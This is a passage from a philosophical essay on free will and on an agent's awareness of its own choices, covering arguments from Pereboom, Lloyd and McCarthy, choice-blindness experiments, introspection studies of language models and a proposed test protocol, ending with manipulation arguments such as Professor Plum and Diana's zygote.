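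Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, answers with two conditions from Pereboom's earlier work. First, for each action she is considering, the deliberator must not be certain that she will do it or that she won't, and she must not believe that doing it conflicts with anything she is treating as settled. Second, she must believe of each action that if she judged it best, she would normally do it because of her deliberation. The man in the room fails the second condition, because he might judge the left door best and then find it locked. A determinist choosing a shirt meets it, since she expects to end up wearing whichever shirt she judges best. Caruso also points out that he chose his clothes one morning while believing in determinism, but this won't persuade his opponents, who can reply that his beliefs were inconsistent when he did so.

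*Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) concludes that Pereboom still hasn't explained the difference between cases where deliberating is irrational and cases where it is appropriate. The locked door blocks the man after he decides, while the causes that determine the determinist's choice of shirt come before she decides, and it isn't obvious why only the later obstacle should make deliberating irrational. The best answer is probably that the earlier causes work through her deliberation. If she skipped it, she would lose the process by which the past settles what she wears, whereas the man can't unlock a door by thinking about it.

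Nelkin drew a much bolder conclusion in her dissertation, *Rational Deliberation and the Sense of Freedom* (1995). She argued that rational deliberators are free because they have a sense of freedom by their very nature, and anyone who has it by nature is free. The second premise rests on the Kantian idea that reason cannot be the source of an illusion, which is a strong assumption. A deterministic program might have to treat its moves as open in order to search through them, and this would explain the sense of freedom whether or not it was accurate. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* notes that accounts based on what a deliberator knows can explain what our freedom consists in if we are free, and why we seem free if we aren't.

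### Lloyd's test

The hiker doesn't know which path he will take until he decides. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, argues that there is no general way to find out more quickly than by deciding.

He models a decider as a program that must answer a yes-or-no question within a time limit, with silence counting as "no". Suppose a method could always correctly predict, within the same limit, how any such decider will answer any question. We number the deciders and the questions, and use the method to build a contrary decider. When it receives question 1, it predicts how decider 1 would answer and gives the opposite answer. It does the same for question 2 and decider 2, and so on.

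| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | yes | no | no |
| Decider 2 | no | no | yes |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Contrary decider | no | yes | no |

The contrary decider disagrees with decider 1 about question 1, with decider 2 about question 2, and so on down the list, so it can't be any decider on the list, however long the list is. But the list is supposed to include every decider that keeps to the time limit. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so if the prediction method keeps to the limit, the contrary decider does too and should be on the list. To avoid this contradiction, the method must sometimes take longer than the deciders it predicts.

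If there is no time limit, a similar argument based on Alan Turing's work shows that no method can always predict what a decider will choose, or even whether she will reach a decision. Lloyd applies the time-limited result to deciders that can simulate any program, including themselves, and concludes that simulating one's own decision takes longer than making it.

The proof only covers methods that have to work for every decider. Such methods must fail to predict some decisions, but many others are easy to predict. Lloyd, for example, spent years studying the menu at length at the same Santa Fe restaurant and then always ordering the same thing. He also writes that anyone predicting our decisions must put in at least as much effort as we do "on average", but the argument only supports the claim that they sometimes must.

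It would also be odd if a person's freedom depended on how fast a computer could simulate their choice. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine scientists who scan a cook called John and his apartment at night, lock the data and a computer in a safe, and let the computer simulate what he will make for breakfast. In the morning John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The simulation gives the same answer, whether it finishes half an hour before he decides or some time afterwards. Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the simulation had to reproduce his thoughts about his wife to be correct. They conjecture that a successful simulation typically would, but they have not proved it.

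Lloyd turns his result into a test with four questions, which the system puts to itself:

1. Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in what it needs for a decision, processes it and issues the decision?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

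Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe that they have free will. The fourth question is a check, because the proof implies that anyone who answers yes to all four is wrong about something. A thermostat is a decider, but it has only two internal states, too few to hold a model of itself.

A smartphone's operating system comes much closer, and Lloyd says it seems to meet all the criteria. It decides which apps run and when to interrupt them, and it allocates memory, including its own. With extra memory when needed, it could simulate any other program. Nobody has set it up to answer questions about its decisions, but Lloyd sees no obstacle to doing so. He invents an interview in which an operating system crashes when asked about its free will.

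I take this to show that the criteria are too easy to meet. An operating system keeps track of its own memory through an entry in a table, much as the rota keeps track of Ruth through the entry "R. Kemp". None of the four questions tests whether the system represents a decision as still to be made, or as its own. The questions contain the word "I", but Lloyd concedes that a trivial machine could have the answers yes, yes, yes and no wired into it, and that we would not have to believe its answers. He offers the test only as a test of whether something believes itself free, though, and says that passing it does not require consciousness.

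### Knowing that there is a choice

In a footnote to *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) object to Lloyd that being unable to predict an outcome doesn't produce the feeling of free will. I can't predict my next sneeze, for example, but I don't feel that I am choosing it. In their view, the feeling comes from recognising that there are choices and that selecting one will take more computation.

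Blum and Blum work this out for an imagined machine with many processors. At every tick of its clock, each processor submits a small piece of information to a competition. The winning piece enters a short-term store, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors. Blum and Blum count whatever the machine broadcasts as a conscious thought. During a chess game, it might broadcast "Which move should I make?" Several processors then submit suggestions, and the machine broadcasts the winning one.

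Because they define free will itself as the ability to violate physics, they have to describe ordinary choice in other terms. The *exercise* of free will is choosing whichever option the agent believes has the greatest utility, which is close to McCarthy's simple deterministic free will. The *feeling* of free will is the conscious thinking that goes on while the machine works out what to do. It depends on the machine's knowing that it has choices, that it can evaluate them and that it can rightly take credit for what it decides. (Whether any of this feels like something to the machine is a further question.)

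If someone asks the machine how it reached a decision, it can repeat what it broadcast, but it has no access to the suggestions that lost or to what each processor did on its own. Some of its decisions will therefore seem to come from nowhere, as some of ours do.

Taking credit is the weakest part of the account. The machine credits itself with a decision because the decision came from inside it. But Blum and Blum note that an outside operator could install a processor whose submissions always win, and they agree that the machine's deliberation would then not be autonomous. If that processor suggested chess moves, the machine would presumably take credit for those too, since the broadcasts would look the same.

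Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, starts from early planning programs, which begin with their current state and label every state they can find a way to get to as "reachable". If such a program can get from San Jose to San Francisco, and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable as well. It has to label its own basic actions reachable from the outset, or it would have nothing to search. Yudkowsky thinks human brains do something similar, and that "I could do that" is how the label feels from the inside. The labels only record what would happen *if* the planner produced each action, and like McCarthy and Hayes's reasoning program, the planner can't determine which one it will produce until it has finished. Determinism seems to clash with the labels because people take it to mean that all their actions except one are impossible.

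*The Ultimate Source* attributes the feeling of freedom to the combination of not knowing which decision one will make and having the options labelled as reachable. Requiring both excludes the sneeze, which is unpredictable but isn't the output of any plan. The two conditions nearly match the pair of presumptions Kapitan proposed twenty-two years earlier.

A system can label options reachable without being aware of itself as the chooser, as when a route planner labels Berkeley reachable for any driver who asks. The agent in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* comes closer to this awareness because it reasons about its own output. It tries to prove what would follow if it returned each possible value, then returns the value with the best proven result. In Newcomb's problem, the paper's example, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that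 box and leave another containing $1,000. The agent can prove that taking only the closed box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

All but one of these proofs start from a false supposition, which is a problem if the agent can prove beforehand what it will do. If it could prove that it would take one box, then supposing that it took both would produce a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, including that taking both boxes leads to a trillion dollars. So an agent of this design must not be able to prove what it will do before it has done it, which is the logical counterpart of the hiker's "I've not yet made up my mind."

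Even this agent identifies itself only because its programmer set it up to prove things about its own program. If we copied the proofs into another program, they would still be about the first.

### What the awareness is for

An agent that only compares consequences can pick the best available offer. Knowing that it is the chooser becomes useful when it makes other choices before or after this one.

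One use is *keeping options open*. McCarthy gives the example of a student who can apply to any university next year and so needn't make up her mind now. He later proposed a way to compare how free two situations are:

$$s_1 \geq_{freedom} s_2 \;\leftrightarrow\; \forall f\,[\exists a\,\text{Holds}(f, \text{Result}(\text{Does}(p, a), s_2)) \rightarrow \exists a\,\text{Holds}(f, \text{Result}(\text{Does}(p, a), s_1))]$$

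Person *p* is at least as free in situation 1 as in situation 2 if every condition *f* that she could bring about by a single action in situation 2 is one she could also bring about by a single action in situation 1. If Ruth pays a small deposit at noon to hold the church hall until six, she can still put on the play outdoors or cancel it, and she can also move it indoors, so she is at least as free as before. The formula can't compare two situations that each offer something the other lacks, and it treats a worthless extra option like a valuable one.

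A program could follow this rule just by scoring situations by what it can reach from them, without any idea that it is a chooser. Ruth, by contrast, pays the deposit because she expects to decide again at five, when the forecast will be better. If she thought someone else would decide then, she might reasonably leave the deposit to them.

People sometimes want fewer choices, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love someone until death. McCarthy found this too difficult to formalise, but he suggested two reasons for it: a commitment may bring a benefit now, or the person may fear that her preferences will change. Suppose Ruth knows that the actors always talk her into going ahead. At noon she tells the box office to cancel and refund everyone if the wind passes 40 miles an hour, so that by six there is nothing left to argue about. To do this, she has to represent her later self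 as a chooser who will want something different. A chess program also plans around its own later moves, but its plans normally rely on it ranking positions then as it does now.

She can do this only by predicting her own decision, which is consistent with what Kapitan and Lloyd say. Lloyd's proof rules out a method that works for every decider, but Ruth needs only the evidence that she gave in on the last four windy evenings. Kapitan's deliberator must take herself not to know what she will do, but that applies only while she is deciding, at six. At noon she can treat her later decision as a fact to plan around. Mr Hawkins does much the same when he asks for a reminder, except that he is guarding against forgetting rather than changing his mind.

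*Regret* requires knowing a past act as one's own. McCarthy says a robot should be able to represent thoughts such as "Yesterday I could have made my reservation and got a cheap fare" so that it can learn from its past. Learning alone doesn't need the "I", since Ruth's colleague can read the log and learn that the theatre cancelled too early. But if Ruth knows that the decision was hers, she can also learn that she panics at forecasts, and do something about it before the next storm. McCarthy also gives the questions "Did I make the wrong decision just now? Can I reverse it?", which an agent would have no particular reason to ask if it didn't know the decision was its own.

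All of these uses connect one choice with another. On a single evening, Ruth might have compared the hall with the lawn just as well if she had never thought of herself as the one comparing them. So for a single act, McCarthy's view of self-awareness as a further grade of free will seems better than making it a condition of free will. The case for a condition is stronger when we ask whether an agent is free over months or years, because an agent that can't recognise its past and future decisions as its own can't hold itself to a promise or decide to break one.

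## Testing self-awareness of choice in people and language models

An agent has to recognise its own decisions to keep its promises, and people are worse at this than most of them expect. A test that ordinary adults fail is too strict for a machine, so the results from people should come first.

### The wrong photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. Each person saw 15 pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

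Participants noticed the swap immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting those who mentioned it only in the interview afterwards, they caught no more than 26%. Participants who saw fairly dissimilar faces did no better than the others. Those with unlimited time did somewhat better than those with two or five seconds, but even when the faces were also dissimilar, they immediately noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

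Participants also explained choices they had not made, defending a face they had rejected at about the same length, and with as much detail, emotion and confidence, as one they had chosen. Some cited a feature that only the rejected face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde might say she liked the dark hair. Others praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling, so they had retained something of their original choice.

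According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swap and were too polite to say so. In a later study with faces and abstract patterns, Johansson, Hall and Sikstrom found that people often remembered the swapped choice as their own. People also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people very confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they got it through an incorrect action.

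Choice blindness, as Johansson and colleagues call the effect, concerns the fourth sense of self-awareness, which is recognizing an act afterwards as one's own. The participants presumably knew that they had to choose and that nobody else was choosing for them, which is all the candidate definition requires. But they did not reliably know which face they had picked, and little depended on it. With more at stake, Ruth would probably notice if the log showed that she had gone ahead with a play she remembers cancelling.

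### Late awareness and borrowed movements

In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues published an experiment in which people flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a fast clock. Afterwards, the participants reported what the clock had shown when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain's motor areas. On average, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but participants dated the urge to only about 200 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that earlier brain activity causes the conscious intention.

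Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered another explanation of the readiness potential in 2012. Activity in the motor areas drifts up and down at random, and without a cue, a person may move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. Researchers find the readiness potential by aligning many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. Because every recording ends in a crossing, the average rises towards the threshold even if the brain had not yet decided to move when the rise began.

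Levy (2024), in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, notes that other researchers have replicated Libet's basic finding, so the dispute is about what it means. Forming an intention and becoming aware of it are probably different brain processes, and the awareness may well come later. He thinks this delay doesn't matter to freedom if the function of consciousness is to integrate information rather than to make the decision.

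The delay matters even less to the second and third senses, which are representing a decision as unmade and identifying oneself as the decider. Libet's participants had agreed to choose when to move, so they could represent that decision as open, and as theirs, from the start of the session. They used the clock only to report when they noticed one particular urge.

Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley argued that people infer that they caused an action from the thoughts that preceded it. Levy describes experiments in which someone else moved a participant's hand to point at an icon. Participants felt more like the author of the movement if they had just heard the icon's name. But when they were not the author, their ratings never passed the midpoint of a scale from "not at all" to "very much", so the experiment made them less sure but did not really fool them.

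This evidence also concerns the fourth sense. Mistakes about authorship show that a test needs some trials in which the agent did not perform the action, because otherwise an agent that claims every action will get a perfect score. They do not show that the feeling of authorship is unrelated to acting, just as visual illusions do not show that seeing is unrelated to what is in front of us.

### A robot hears its own voice

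In 2015, Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute gave three small robots a puzzle adapted from one by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The experimenters told the robots that two of them had received a "dumbing pill", which would stop them from speaking, and that the third had received a placebo. In reality, the experimenters had switched off two of the robots' voices. When an experimenter asked which pill they had received, one robot stood up and said that it didn't know. It then recognised its own voice and said that it could now prove it had not received the dumbing pill.

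To solve the puzzle, the robot had to connect a voice in the room with itself, so the test bears on the third sense. But anyone in the room who saw which robot was speaking could have drawn the same conclusion. The robot learned about itself by observing its own behaviour rather than by introspection. Its programmers had also supplied the rules of inference and the link between "this voice" and "me".

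*Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots*, by Bello, Licato and Bringsjord, applies similar logic to a choice. Their simulated robot can give an injured man a medical kit or push him off a ledge into lava. Whenever the robot intends to help him, a virus takes over its movements and makes it attack him. The robot's rules imply that anyone who knowingly causes an injury intends it, so the robot concludes that it intended both to help the man and to harm him, which is a contradiction.

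The researchers then added an ownership rule. Roughly, it counts an outcome as the robot's own doing if the robot formed the intention, perceives itself carrying it out and knows of no other cause. With this rule and a means of controlling itself, the robot foiled the hijacking. This shows a practical use for the third and fourth senses, since an agent that can recognise a movement as not its own can try to stop it. Because the researchers wrote the rule, the result doesn't show that a machine can acquire this ability without being given one.

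### Predicting oneself

The candidate definition doesn't specify how an agent must learn that a decision is its own. Ruth, for example, can find out from the rota. But a language model can produce the claim that it weighed its options whether or not it did, so researchers also use tests of introspection, which check whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal state.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of it. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as what the second character of its answer would be if it had to complete a certain sentence. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour and tested both models on new kinds of tasks. Both had to answer without first reasoning in writing.

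Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% when Llama predicted it. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama barely improved after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap.

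In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a different model, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions about its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had memorised.

The advantage was narrow. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting something about a long reply, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give way to pressure, which is probably the closest of these tasks to knowing one's own weaknesses as a chooser. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

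*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using models without special training. One task asked models to predict, without reasoning in writing, what they would choose in ethical dilemmas after reasoning. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021). GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its choices after reasoning than were the answers it gave when it had to choose immediately.

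Similarity could explain such results without introspection, as Song and colleagues argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). A model predicts similar models better than dissimilar ones, and it is most similar to itself. Once they took similarity into account, they found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves. Naphade and colleagues compared each model with the average of its peers, which doesn't answer the objection. The experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed is harder to explain this way, but a model could also succeed at it by running through its answer internally, without any representation of itself.

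Self-prediction is also an awkward test of the awareness condition. On Kapitan's account, a deliberator must not yet believe that she will do one thing or the other. A model that predicts its choice is more like Ruth at noon, when she expects to give in at six. Self-prediction is relevant to the third sense, because the model has to predict its own behavior and not that of models in general, but it doesn't show that the model represents a decision as unmade.

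### Reporting what moves one's choices

Researchers can also train a preference into a model and then ask the model about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes two examples. Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each option's features. For example, a purchasing agent trained this way might give delivery time three times the weight of price. The models could report their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate.

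The random weights are a good control because nobody could guess them. Most people would guess that a buyer cares about price, so a model that said it cared about price would prove little. But according to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), Plunkett and colleagues accept that the models may be reporting stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happens. A person who says "I'm hopeless with money" may also be reporting a stored fact.

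None of the four senses requires an agent to know why it tends to choose as it does, though knowing this would help it learn from the decisions it recognises as its own.

### Words put in a model's mouth

Lindsey's most relevant experiment resembles the swapped-photograph experiment. Software can write the beginning of a model's reply for it, which engineers call *prefilling*. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it.

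Models usually said that "bread" was an accident. This proves little by itself, because anyone could see that the word had nothing to do with the sentence. So Lindsey changed the model's internal state without changing the text, using a method called *concept injection*. He recorded the activity that "bread" normally produced in the model, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference while the model was reading the sentence.

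Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, then disowned the word less often. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the reply, did not have the same effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on the state it was in before the word appeared, not only on how well the word fitted the sentence. When it accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of it, much as people did with the wrong photograph.

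This is the language-model experiment that bears most directly on the fourth sense. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and the effect was stronger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in other Claude models. Calling the earlier state an "intention" is an interpretation, because the model may only be checking whether a word matches what it was about to produce. Such a check would help it distinguish its own output from someone else's, but producing a word is very different from deciding whether to grant a refund.

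### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The ordinary released models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Their true false-alarm rate is therefore probably below 3%, which is too low for luck to explain the 20% success rate.

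The result depended on the question. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. He ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may behave differently.

Later researchers have found similar effects in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which a little extra training raised detection to up to 95.5%, with no false alarms. Those models also named 71.2% of concepts absent from their training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injecting a concept changed the probabilities a model gave to possible answers, even though the model usually denied noticing anything. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks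 access to the state in question.

Singh and colleagues tested what the successful models were detecting by adding trials in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, also reported many of these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Both models may have detected only that something was odd.

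The researchers couldn't repeat this experiment on Claude because nobody outside Anthropic can alter its internal state. Opus 4.1 also had to name the injected concept, which requires more than detecting that something is unusual. But injecting a concept also makes a model more likely to say the related word, so a model that detected only that something was unusual could then say the word and appear to have recognized the concept.

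Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found another reason for caution. They gave a model nine sentences and altered its internal state at every word of one of them:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, r\, \hat{v}$$

Here *hₜ* is the internal state at token *t*, *v̂* is a direction of length 1, *r* is the typical size of the model's states at that layer and *α* is the strength of the change. With *α* = 4, OLMo 3 32B correctly identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when the researchers made the change at the first layer, and 37.7% of the time when they made it six layers later. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

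When the change was made at the first layer, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state found the sentence 99.1% of the time. A classifier could do this 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. The change apparently leaves such an obvious trace that a model could report it without any general ability to look inward.

A model makes no choice when it finds an altered sentence or an injected concept, so these experiments provide no evidence about any of the four senses. They matter because they show that what a model says about itself can sometimes depend on its internal state, and that a test can easily overstate this dependence.

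### How much to demand

Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed in 2025 that a report counts as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. Their example is a model that correctly infers from what it has written whether its temperature setting is high or low. But another model could infer the same thing from the same text. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter criterion from Song and colleagues, which requires a model's method of learning about itself to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with equal or less computation.

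Singh and colleagues also want evidence that the model represents its own state *as* its own. A program might print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a limit. It could be very accurate, and an outsider without access to that number could not match it, but the program would have no representation of itself. They think settling whether a model has such a representation will require evidence about how the model works as well as what it answers.

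The candidate definition falls between these standards. An agent that only infers its choices from a transcript may know what it did without having known that the decision was its own to make. But the definition requires a representation that the agent can use, not a special mechanism for inspecting itself. It seems excessive to ask for more than a single internal state that represents a decision as the agent's own, stops the agent from waiting for someone else and lets it explain the delay to a customer.

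In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for states with such broad use. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal state would affect its chance of outputting that word now or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This lets them list the words a model is ready to output at any moment, whether or not it outputs them.

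According to Anthropic's summary, Claude still conversed normally when researchers blocked these states, but it lost its higher-order abilities. The states therefore resemble access consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model feels anything.

Some of the words suggest that a model monitors what it does. When the researchers prefilled a reply that went against the model's preferences, the word "BUT" appeared internally. When the model played a character other than Claude, "fictional" appeared. This might be an early sign of the fourth sense. However, "but" is also likely to follow any out-of-character remark, whoever makes it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could attribute the same remark to another speaker and see whether the "BUT" fades.

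### Asking a model whether it has free will

A model's answer to "Do you have free will?" is weak evidence, because people have written both answers many times and a developer can train a model to give either one. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises. Versions that Anthropic had trained to refuse less did better, but some of them also claimed to notice injected concepts when nothing had been injected.

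Asking a model whether it has free will also lacks a control condition. A tester who doesn't already know whether the model has free will can't tell which yes answers are false alarms. The question isn't about any particular decision either, so the answer doesn't bear on any of the four senses. A philosopher can deny having free will and still know that it's her turn to order lunch.

### A protocol

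The refund agent can illustrate a better test. The tester sets up four kinds of claim. The rota assigns each claim to a numbered agent, and the agent gets its own number from a separate document. The table shows what the agent should do in each case.

| | The rota names this agent | The rota names another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has decided yet | Decide | Leave it, or contact the other agent |
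| Someone has decided, but the file doesn't show the result | Look up the result | Look up the result |

The rows test the second sense and the columns test the third. The tester must report all four results, because an agent that decides every undecided claim, whoever it belongs to, still gets three right. As a control, the tester changes the agent's number but not the claim, which should change the agent's behaviour only in the top row.

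A program could pass by matching numbers, so the tester should also refer to the decider in unfamiliar ways, such as "whoever approved the last claim from this address". To test the first sense, the tester can add claims for which both approving and refusing would be bad, and see whether the agent looks for another solution.

After the agent decides, the tester swaps some of its decisions in the record and asks which ones it made. The decisions should be close calls, so that a swapped one doesn't look out of character. Two observers judge the same records. One is a different model that has seen many of the agent's past decisions, and the other is a copy of the agent that reads the records as somebody else's. If the agent beats only the first observer, it may just know what agents like itself tend to do. If it beats both, having made the decision seems to give it extra information.

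Suppose the agent claims 80 of its own 100 decisions and 30 of 100 swapped ones. Its score is 80 − 30 = 50 points. An observer credits the agent with 70 of the real decisions and 35 of the swapped ones, which gives 35 points. The agent leads by 15 points, with a standard error of about

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 9$$

The lead is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it could easily be luck. With 400 decisions of each kind, the same percentages would give a standard error of 4.5 points and a convincing lead. (This treats the agent's mistakes and the observer's as independent. If they tend to go wrong on the same claims, comparing them claim by claim would need fewer trials.)

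A tester who can alter the agent's internal state should then repeat Lindsey's check. Injecting the concept "refuse" before the agent decides should make it more likely to accept a swapped-in refusal as its own. Injecting "refuse" after the decision, injecting an unrelated concept, or adding a sentence to the file that praises the refusal should not have this effect.

The agent fails the first part if changing the number or the state of the claim doesn't change what it does. It fails the second part if it claims swapped decisions as often as its own, if it does no better than the observers, or if irrelevant changes affect its answers as much as the relevant one. Only the first part tests what the candidate definition requires. For the second part, the tester should give the same records to human clerks who made similar decisions, because an agent that misses three swaps out of four is no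 worse than the clerks if they miss as many.

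## Whether a choice belongs to the agent or to its makers

The shop's refund agent could pass every test described so far and still face the most common objection to artificial free will. The objection is that the choice really belonged to others, because the developer trained the agent, the shop set its goal and a customer's message prompted it to act.

Ada Lovelace made a similar point in the nineteenth century when she wrote that a computing machine can do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (quoted in Delarivière). Reid had already applied the idea to people in 1788. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that if one being causes the determination of another's will, directly or through instruments, the act belongs solely to the first being.

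Delarivière borrows his answer to Lovelace from Dennett. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by finding and exploiting a flaw in his game that its designers had not found for it. The designers deserve congratulations, but so do Kasparov's teachers when he wins, and this takes no credit away from him. Delarivière also doesn't think that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide up. If a man tells a friend that he plans to shoot the president and the friend gives him a gun, the friend becomes responsible too, but the gunman is no less responsible. On this view, a decision about a refund could belong to both the agent and the shop.

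That argument answers the objection when makers build something cleverer than themselves. It is less convincing when the makers decide what their creation will want, and philosophers have developed this version of the objection as it applies to people.

### Professor Plum

An early version of the manipulation argument comes from Richard Taylor, whom McKenna (2014) quotes in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*. A physiologist wires a man to a panel of buttons that each produce a desire. The physiologist presses one, and the man wants to squeeze a trigger, does so, and kills a passer-by. Taylor calls the man a puppet, even though nothing stopped him from doing what he wanted.

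Robert Kane uses the example of Walden Two, the utopia in B. F. Skinner's novel. Its citizens can do whatever they like, because their community has conditioned them since childhood to like only what they can have. They are content with the desires that move them, so they meet Frankfurt's requirement for free will. Kane thinks their wills still aren't their own, since other people created their purposes. Critics say something similar about training a language model.

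Derk Pereboom's four-case argument connects examples like these to ordinary life. In every case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions that several leading compatibilists propose. He acts in character and on no irresistible desire, he endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons in a sane pattern, and he can regulate his conduct by moral reasons. Only the origin of his selfishness varies:

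- *The button*: neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to lead to the killing. In Pereboom's original version, they produced each of his states moment by moment.
- *The program*: neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to weigh reasons in an often selfish way. They can't control him directly.
- *The upbringing*: Plum's family and community trained him to be just as selfish when he was too young to resist.
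- *The ordinary case*: Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and it made him just as selfish.

Pereboom expects us to say that Plum isn't responsible in the button case. Programming Plum in advance only adds a delay between the scientists' actions and his, which seems no reason to change the verdict. A strict upbringing is a more familiar cause than a program, but Plum had no more say in it. In the ordinary case, the causes are everywhere instead of in one household. If none of these steps makes a relevant difference, Plum isn't responsible in the ordinary case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

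As Caruso (2014) explains, Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean that a person deserves blame just because she did the act knowing it was wrong, and not because blaming her would do some good. The candidate definition has no condition about desert. Plum apparently meets it in all four cases, at least if the scientists let his reasoning run its course. The argument therefore doesn't show that a trained agent fails the definition. It does challenge anyone who thinks free will is whatever makes people deserve blame, since they may need a fifth condition about where an agent's goals came from.

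### Diana and the zygote

Alfred Mele's example involves no interference with a living person. Diana is a goddess who knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote in a woman called Mary, choosing its atoms so that the event will happen. The zygote grows into Ernie, a sane and self-controlled man whom nobody coerces. At thirty, he deliberates carefully, judges a certain action best and does it, and the event happens as Diana planned.

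The zygote argument's first premise is that Ernie is neither free nor responsible, because of the way Diana produced his zygote. Its second premise is that his zygote's origin doesn't differ significantly from that of any other zygote in a deterministic universe. The argument concludes that determinism rules out free action. Mele is undecided about the first premise.

*The Zygote Argument remixed* (Fischer, 2011) starts with John and Mary, who conceive Ernie by accident when their contraception fails. The accident doesn't seem to affect whether Ernie acts freely thirty years later. It wouldn't matter if they had wanted a child, or even if they had timed the conception believing this would make their son do one particular thing at thirty. If the parents' plans are irrelevant, Diana's should be too. Fischer concludes that the argument ends in a stalemate, because people who begin with Diana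 will doubt Ernie's freedom and people who begin with John and Mary won't.

Mickelson argues instead that the problem is Ernie's having no part in creating himself, and that this is not due to deterministic laws. If free will requires self-creation, nobody has it in any universe.

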